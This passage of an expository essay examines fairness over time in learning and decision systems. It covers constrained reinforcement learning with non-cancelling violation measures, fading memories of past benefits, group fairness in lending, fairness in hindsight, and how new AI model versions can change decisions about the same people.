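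Some research on group fairness lets good periods offset violations too. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues subtract a limit from the disparity between groups in each episode. They add up the results over all episodes before replacing a negative total with zero, so a very equal episode can offset an unequal one.

Whether cancelling is acceptable depends on who is present in each episode. If an episode is one person's whole stay, good and bad months within it can offset each other, while the non-cancelling measure prevents one person's gains from offsetting another's losses. This is close to what the separateness of persons requires. If episodes follow the calendar, long ones can hide poor treatment of people who were present for only part of them. With episodes of 30 months, Plan B's first episode totals 150, exactly 5 a month, so its violation is zero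 by either measure, even though patients who left in the first year never got more than 2.

### "Safe in most episodes"

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) limits the total violation of a Lagrangian algorithm, which puts adjustable weights on the constraints, without letting good periods offset bad ones. Earlier Lagrangian algorithms had guarantees only when such offsetting was allowed, though slower methods based on linear programming already had the stricter guarantee. To learn about its environment, the 2023 algorithm first runs a policy already known to be safe. It then explores with an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Ignoring logarithms, the total violation over K episodes grows no faster than √K.

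The 2024 paper proved a weaker result for a more practical kind of algorithm, which updates the policy and the constraint penalties together in small steps. Under the paper's algorithm, the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In simple simulated environments, this held for its algorithm but not for the standard versions.

With such guarantees, an agent is close to safe in most episodes. If the total violation over a million episodes is at most 1,000, then at most 10,000 episodes, or 1%, can fall short by 0.1 or more. But those could be the first 10,000, and early violations are the most likely because the agent has learned least by then. Plan B easily meets this standard, since its total violation never exceeds 36, however long the service runs. The non-cancelling measure stops later cohorts from offsetting an early harm, but a guarantee about the measure's growth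 can still make that harm negligible in the long run.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, satisfies the constraint in every episode. Earlier algorithms achieved this for problems with few states, and this one works for very large problems if their rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. The algorithm needs a policy known to be safe by some margin ξ, and uses that policy whenever its estimate of the policy's safety is too uncertain. Otherwise, it chooses a policy using optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of safety. In a simpler version with one step per episode, the number of times the algorithm falls back on the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

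This would protect Plan B's first patients, but the method must start from a plan like Plan A. Plan A has a margin of 1 if the floor is 5, but no margin if the floor is 6, in which case the method cannot use it. A smaller margin also raises the bound on lost reward, which is proportional to √K/ξ, where ξ is the margin.

The constraint applies to an episode's expected total, not to each step. Kitamura and colleagues defend this with the example of a drone, which may use a lot of power for a short time as long as its battery doesn't run out. This makes sense for a battery, and often for a single patient. But if an episode is a month with many patients, a floor on the average still lets the system treat some of them badly.

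### Agents that remember what people received

If the same patients return, fairness can require repaying them later, and the agent needs to know whom to repay. The price λ already serves as a simple memory. If it starts at zero and never hits the cap, then under Plan B λ/η rises to 36 by the end of the first year and then falls by 2 a month, reaching zero at month 30. But λ is a single number for the whole service, so the agent cannot tell from it which patients went short.

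The agents that Kumar and Yeoh study keep a running total of each person's benefits, discounting past benefits by a factor between 0 (no memory) and 1 (perfect recall). In their experiment, an agent distributes two indivisible items among ten people at each step. Each person's benefit from an item is a random number between 0 and 1, but for two advantaged people it is always at least 0.8. An agent that only maximized total benefit would keep favouring those two.

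Kumar and Yeoh trained the agent for a million steps with factors of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1. Fairness made up 90% of its reward. They measured fairness by the lowest remembered total in some runs and by Nash welfare in others. They divided each run into episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps and repeated every setting ten times.

Without memory, the agent's allocations were very unequal. With perfect recall, it learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than the agent with no memory. Agents with fading memories could learn at every episode length. A factor of 0.9 was enough with Nash welfare, while protecting the worst-off person required 0.99. Kumar and Yeoh think this is because the lowest total often doesn't change, so the agent gets less feedback.

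They attribute the failure of perfect recall to totals that grow without limit. A remembered total never exceeds 100 times the largest possible benefit when the factor is 0.99, but it can reach about 10,000 times that benefit in the longest episodes when the factor is 1. A million training steps also contain only 100 episodes of that length, so the agent gets little practice with large totals.

But this doesn't show that an agent has to forget. If the aim is to raise the lowest total, only the differences between people's totals matter. The agent could subtract the lowest total from everyone's after each step without losing any information it needs. The remaining numbers would stay small as long as it treated people fairly. The experiment didn't test this kind of memory, so the results show only that raw totals are hard to learn from.

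Totals also favour newcomers, even when people who joined earlier had worse treatment. A fading average, which Kumar and Yeoh also define, could avoid this. If it counted only the months since each person joined, it would be 2 for a patient who had just finished Plan B's first year and 7 for someone who had just finished a first month at the higher level. The agent could then use these averages to identify who had been treated worse.

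### Should old debts fade?

Suppose an agent records each patient's shortfall below 5 and lets it fade by 10% a month. After Plan B's first year, a patient is 36 points short, but the recorded total is 21.5. If the operators do nothing for another two years, it falls to 1.7. If the shortfall fades by 1% a month instead, the recorded total is 34 after the first year and 27 two years later. At 10% a month, operators can erase most of what they owe by waiting, which is a strong reason to think the fading is unfair.

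Kumar and Yeoh support fading with research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive more as time passes, which suggests that users might accept fading. But only the person who was harmed can forgive, so designers cannot grant forgiveness to their own system. The views about equality and time do not support a factor of 0.99 either, because someone who cares about complete lives should want a factor of 1 and someone who compares people only at the same date should want 0.

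Fading is easier to defend when the harm wears off. A month of itching two years ago may have left no trace, while a month without blood pressure tablets may have done lasting damage. Kumar and Yeoh consider full memory especially relevant to long-term health care and education funding. They also calculate half-lives, which could help a designer choose a fading rate that suits how long the harm lasts. A factor of 0.9, for example, halves a past benefit's weight in about 6.6 steps. A designer could also record patients' present health, which already reflects any lasting damage.

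Fading is also harmless when the memory does not record a debt to anyone. To stop the swings between unsafe and overcautious policies, the 2024 algorithm from Müller and colleagues rewards some randomness in the policy and slightly shrinks the penalty weight λ after each episode. This shrinking is mathematically the same operation as Kumar and Yeoh's, but nobody loses a claim to compensation, because λ is used only to steer the agent.

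### Groups whose members change

Much research on long-term fairness compares groups, such as men and women who apply for loans. A group's members change over time, so a later gain for the group may not reach the people who lost earlier.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, call a policy fair if both groups can expect the same total gain in qualifications over the whole process. Gains and losses add up, so only the starting and final levels matter. A group that goes from 5 to 2 and then to 7 counts as gaining 2, just like one that rises steadily from 5 to 7. The rule also allows an initial gap to persist, since a group that rises from 3 to 5 also gains 2.

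Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, instead require the gap between groups to stay below a limit at every step, so later equality cannot offset an earlier gap. This gap is hard to measure because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose the aim is to approve equal shares of the creditworthy people in each group. Everyone whose repayment is known was approved, so the approval rate in the lender's own records is 100% for both groups, whatever the true gap. They therefore predict the missing outcomes and keep a margin for error. For some fairness measures, to guarantee a true gap of at most 0.1, both the observed gap and the distortion from wrong predictions must be at most 0.05.

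*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) gives a more optimistic view of waiting. In its model, borrowers gain points on a credit score when they repay and lose points when they default. A policy is fair if, afterwards, the two groups' average scores differ by no more than some limit. In a single round, meeting a very strict limit can cost a lender nearly all its profit, even if the groups start out almost identical.

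Over many rounds, the lender can do better by lending to everyone whose score it expects to rise, including people on whom it expects to lose money at first. Their scores climb towards the maximum, so the gap narrows and the lender recovers its early losses. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives, one of which aimed for a gap of zero in every round. Jabbari and Wang therefore describe the cost of fairness as "largely transient", provided the lender can absorb the initial loss.

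The theorems limit only the final gap between groups, and the paper leaves fairness at every step for future work. One theorem also requires borrowers to be very reliable. If scores go up to 100 and the better-off group leads by 10 points among people worth selecting, everyone selected must have a default risk of at most 10% divided by a large constant. The policy in that theorem lends only to people who have succeeded so far, so one default can exclude a borrower even as the group's average rises. The simulated borrowers also stay for every round, but real applicants rejected in their fifties may have retired by the time their group catches up.

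Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulating Eutopia* that a gap can grow after a lender has met its fairness target. Their simulator uses income data to create 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men wealthier at the start. Repaid loans make borrowers richer. Wealthier groups apply more often, and approvals encourage further applications. The table gives average results for agents that take these reactions into account.

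| What the agent aims for | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and equal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The agents' penalty works like λ, rising while the target is unmet and falling afterwards. The agent with the equal-approval target met it early, so its penalty fell to the minimum and it then behaved almost like the profit-only agent. Men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, because women gradually stopped applying. With equal-approval targets, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan.

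The wealth target worked better because the effects of past decisions persist in wealth, which in effect gave the agent a lasting memory of them. Richer men kept applying more, which kept reopening the gap, so the penalty stayed in force. Almost everyone received at least one loan, but profit fell by about a third.

A wealth target can also overcompensate. When Palit and colleagues gave it to an agent that ignored how applicants react, women's wealth grew about five times as much as men's, and the final gap was 745. The simulator makes generous lending look better than it is, because borrowers lose nothing when they default. In reality, lending to nearly everyone would leave some people with debts they cannot repay.

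Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy would be better for both the lender and the applicants once it has changed the population. Suppose a default costs a lender four times what a repaid loan earns. The lender then breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, so whether it gains from lending to them depends on how the loan changes them. If the loan leaves disadvantaged applicants in a state that costs the lender less than if it had rejected them, then giving fairness very little weight is a mistake even for the lender. This holds when fairness means helping the worse-off group. If fairness means equalising the groups, the policy may also reject more people in the better-off group, so the lender's gain on the worse-off group has to exceed its loss on the better-off group.

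A lender's results can improve because its applicants are worse off. If its objective counts wrong decisions, rejecting someone who could not repay does not count as an error. People whose finances have collapsed are easy to classify, so the lender's error rate can fall as their prospects get worse. An operator who cites better results as proof that an early sacrifice was worthwhile therefore also needs to show that the people served are doing better.

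## Must similar people be treated alike at different times?

A borrower can accept that a lender turns down people with her income, and still object if it approved someone just like her last month. Her complaint is about unequal treatment, whatever her level of welfare. *Individual fairness*, which *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) introduced, turns this idea into a mathematical condition. It needs a measure d of how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. If φ(c) is the decision for a person with characteristics c, the rule φ is fair if

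|φ(c) − φ(c′)| ≤ K · d(c, c′)

for every pair of people, where K limits how fast decisions may change as people become less alike. Suppose φ is the probability of getting a loan, d is the difference in credit scores and K is 0.1. Applicants with the same score must then have the same chance, and a one-point difference can change it by at most ten percentage points. A sharp cut-off that approves everyone at 60 and nobody at 59 would break the rule.

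This condition ignores dates. Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, extend it to decisions that people receive one after another, provided everyone agrees which decisions are better, as with larger loans or shorter sentences. If x_t is the decision for the person who arrives at time t, with characteristics c_t, they define two rules:

- *Fairness across time*: |x_t − x_s| ≤ K · d(c_t, c_s) for all times t and s.
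- *Fairness in hindsight*: x_t ≥ x_s − K · d(c_t, c_s) whenever s is earlier than t.

Fairness across time compares each decision with all past and future ones. Fairness in hindsight requires only that nobody gets a worse decision than similar people got before.

Suppose all cohorts are similar and each month's welfare level is the decision. Plan A then satisfies both rules. Plan B is fair in hindsight but not across time, because its level rises from 2 to 7. Plan C satisfies neither rule, because patients in month 25 get 5 when similar patients got 8 a month earlier.

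The plan with the worst-off cohorts therefore satisfies fairness in hindsight, and would do so even if its first year were at 0, because the first patients have no predecessors to envy. The operators could make Plan C satisfy both rules by cutting its first two years from 8 to 5, but this would harm 24 cohorts and help nobody. Both rules prevent a particular kind of complaint, but neither guarantees anyone a decent level of welfare.

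### What consistency costs a learning system

Fairness across time makes it almost impossible to learn from mistakes. If a bank knows only applicants' ages, it must lend every 18-year-old the same amount it lent the first. Gupta and Kamble prove that under this constraint regret, here the shortfall from the best individually fair rule, grows in proportion to the number of decisions T. The only exceptions are trivial cases, such as when the same rule is best whatever the bank learns.

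Fairness in hindsight leaves room to learn because decisions can become more favorable over time. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, starts by giving everyone the same small amount ε. It keeps doing so until the data make one explanation of who repays, from a finite list, at least T times as likely as each of the others. It then switches to the best individually fair rule that gives nobody less than ε.

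The algorithm has to start cautiously because it can never become less generous later. A large ε forces the bank to keep lending that much to people it would rather refuse, but with a small ε the bank may learn slowly, since almost anyone can repay a tiny loan. When small loans are as informative as large ones, regret grows only like log T. When the information shrinks in proportion to ε^M, regret grows like T^(M/(M+1)) · log T, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better. The constraint can therefore add a lot of regret. In one of Gupta and Kamble's examples, an unconstrained agent could keep its total regret below 1, because it could learn the truth from a single full-size decision.

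If the bank already knows who repays, fairness in hindsight gives it no lasting advantage over one fixed rule. The regret in these results is the bank's, so low regret doesn't show that the early applicants did well.

### A lending threshold that moves

Suppose a lender approves applicants with credit scores of 70 or more and is considering lowering the threshold to 60. A repaid loan earns 25% of its amount, and a default loses all of it. The lender doesn't know whether people with scores in the 60s default 10% of the time, for an expected profit of 12.5 cents per dollar lent, or 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 25 cents. Over the years, 10,000 people in this group will each ask for $1,000. Under the similarity measure, they are similar to each other but very different from people with scores of 70 or more.

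| Lender's approach to scores in the 60s | Shortfall if 10% default | Shortfall if 40% default |
|---|---|---|
| The same loan for everyone, $333 | $833,000 | $833,000 |
| $10 loans until the evidence is clear | about $5,000 | about $25,000 |
| A 5% chance of a full loan until the evidence is clear | about $100,000 | about $125,000 |

Only the approach in the first row is fair across time. The other two are fair in hindsight. The amount of $333 minimises the larger of the first approach's two possible losses. With $10 loans, the lender needs only about 42 applicants to meet the algorithm's standard of evidence that the group is reliable, and can then lower the threshold to 60.

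But repaying $10 may not show that someone can repay $1,000. If the lender makes only full-size loans, x becomes the probability of approval, as Gupta and Kamble suggest for yes-or-no decisions. The lender then learns nothing from the people it rejects, so it needs more than 800 applicants. If the group turns out to be reliable, the lender will have refused almost 800 people a loan that it later gives to others like them. If the group turns out to be risky, the lender must keep approving 5% of applicants, which means about 500 loans in all and 200 defaults.

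A fairer lender would invite the rejected applicants to apply again once the threshold falls. Neither rule requires this, although it would cost little and would help the people who were denied loans while the lender was learning where to set the threshold.

### Fairness at the time of decision

Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, generalise fairness in hindsight. They take any rule for comparing people at a single date, such as a requirement that students pay at most 90% of the adult price, and use it to compare each new decision with all earlier ones. The rule can cover groups as well as individuals, and it can allow a larger difference in one direction than in the other.

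Suppose neither women's nor men's average salary for a role may be lower than the other's. Under *fairness at the time of decision*, women's average pay in 2022 must be at least as high as men's in 2020, but men's average pay in 2020 need not have been as high as women's in 2022. Average pay is equal within each year and can rise from one year to the next, but never fall. If the rule applied only within each year, average pay could fall by any amount between years, and if it applied across all years, average pay could never change.

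Their algorithms also work when the best decision could lie anywhere in a continuous range. For example, a shop might want to find its most profitable price when it can lower its price but never raise it. The algorithm tries one price, then a slightly lower one, and uses the difference in profit to decide how far to lower the price. It measures this step from the higher of the two prices to avoid lowering the price too far, since it could not raise it again. As it approaches the best price, it moves the two test prices closer together and takes more samples.

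For one or two groups of customers, regret after T decisions grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even without the fairness constraint. For more groups, Salem and colleagues prove a rate of T^(2/3) and conjecture that √T is possible. For a million decisions, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

These results assume that profit changes smoothly with price and curves down on both sides of a single peak. Researchers who assumed less about the curve found that a ban on reversals raises the best achievable rate from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4). Salem and colleagues acknowledge that regret can be high when T is small, and they used smaller samples in their tests on data from a British online retailer.

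They present the rule as a way for companies to guard against discrimination claims when they make a decision, and it does that well. But the shop's first customers pay the highest price, and they may feel cheated when they see what later customers paid.

### When later decisions need to be stricter

Suppose a court uses an algorithm that releases a certain type of defendant before trial, and many of them go on to commit violent crimes. Fairness in hindsight would forbid the court from detaining similar defendants from then on. Starting cautiously avoids this problem, but here caution means jailing people who may be harmless. The court also learns little, because it can't observe what a detained person would have done if released. Gupta and Kamble note that when cautious decisions reveal nothing, regret proportional to T can be unavoidable.

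Salem and colleagues describe a type of rule that suits this case better. It lets the system prefer one person over another only when current evidence makes it sufficiently certain that the preference is justified. Such a rule can become stricter as evidence of danger accumulates, and it doesn't turn an early mistake into a permanent entitlement.

Circumstances can also change. A lawsuit accused Amazon of raising prices of essential goods by more than 450% during the pandemic. Customers tend to see a price rise as unfair unless higher costs explain it, and they underestimate those costs, according to research that Gupta and Kamble cite. Salem and colleagues suggest allowing larger differences as time passes between two decisions. But if the permitted fall were 0.1 points per month, Plan C could decline from 8 to 5 over 30 months, and eventually to 0.

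Gupta and Kamble reject elapsed time as a reason for treating people differently, because it would let a lender treat someone from one group well and a similar person from another group badly, then justify the difference by the time between the two decisions. A better approach is for the similarity measure to include the facts that changed. If bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic, two patients with the same symptoms a year apart are no longer similar cases. Plan C's operators would have a weaker excuse, because they knew from the start that they could not afford their early staffing.

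Consistency can waste scarce resources. Suppose a clinic has 10 appointments a month, with 10 patients in January and 40 in February. If everyone gets an appointment in January, February's patients have only a 25% chance, which violates fairness in hindsight. To comply, the clinic would have to give January's patients a 25% chance too and leave seven or eight appointments empty. Salem and colleagues treat fairness with scarce resources as a separate category, where the aim might be to maximise the lowest share of demand met for any group over the whole period. This is a more sensible goal for the clinic, although it doesn't promise individual patients the same chance as those who came before them.

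### Following precedent

Gupta and Kamble compare fairness in hindsight to *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow earlier rulings in similar cases. Like a decision under their rule, a court ruling affects later cases but seldom reopens earlier ones. They also point out that the law often starts strict on new issues and becomes more liberal as the consequences become clear, as when legislators decriminalise something.

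Legal precedent is a useful but incomplete comparison for fairness in hindsight. A precedent normally binds a court to the same treatment, neither harsher nor more lenient, which is closer to fairness across time. In a dispute between two parties, a decision that is better for one is worse for the other. Higher courts can also overrule a bad precedent even if that makes the law stricter, but fairness in hindsight has no such exception.

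AI systems can follow bad precedents too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested language models that saw past decisions alongside written rules. Four of the seven models shifted their decisions towards the recorded outcomes of very similar cases. Wrong outcomes in the records led a DeepSeek model to make wrong decisions, and neither of two instructions meant to prevent this eliminated the effect. The researchers chose cases that were close calls for DeepSeek, so the influence is probably weaker in clear-cut cases.

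### New versions of the same system

A software update can change how a system treats people overnight, even when the people and the rules stay the same. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) counts any change to a component as a new version, including an edited prompt, a different threshold, or a provider's update to a model that keeps its name. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) reports that one company released a new version 27 days after the previous one. At that pace, a patient who renews a prescription every 30 days could face a different version each time.

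The effects on individuals can be large. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three AI models score the same research proposals. Between versions, 37%, 39% and 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% changed. In the worst case, the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested five version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed how severe the grading was, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so students who wrote equally good essays a month apart could get very different marks.

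Some of this inconsistency occurs without any update. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same 572 CVs, and shortlists changed by up to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two wordings of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in roughly 3% to 4% of cases. Operators should therefore measure how much one version's decisions vary on the same case before they blame an update.

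The right remedy depends on what has changed. If the new version is uniformly harsher, operators can adjust its scores using a fixed set of cases. In Sunkavalli's study, this cut the worst rate of wrongly failed essays at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. If the new version ranks people differently, however, adjusting its scores cannot restore the old order. Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring everyone in that case, and withholding the new version if it can no longer distinguish between cases. They suggest testing a new version with about 200 calls to find out which problem it has.

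Engineers also count *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) explains that these can occur even when average performance improves. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some developers limit the rate of negative flips to zero or a small constant when they train a new version.

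Limiting negative flips differs from fairness in hindsight. If the new version refuses a dangerous prescription that the old one wrongly approved, it violates fairness in hindsight but does not produce a negative flip. A new version that wrongly approves a prescription the old one rightly refused satisfies fairness in hindsight but produces a negative flip. For medical decisions, limiting negative flips is the better goal, although it requires knowing which answers were right.

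Operators who wanted fairness in hindsight could keep every old version running and give each person the most favourable decision. But if each version wrongly approved an independent 5% of unsuitable requests, ten versions together would approve about 40% of them. A more practical policy is to protect only returning patients, by having a physician check any case where a new version would refuse a renewal that the old one would have granted. New patients might still get a different decision from similar people who signed up a week earlier, but nobody would lose a treatment they rely on merely because the software had changed.
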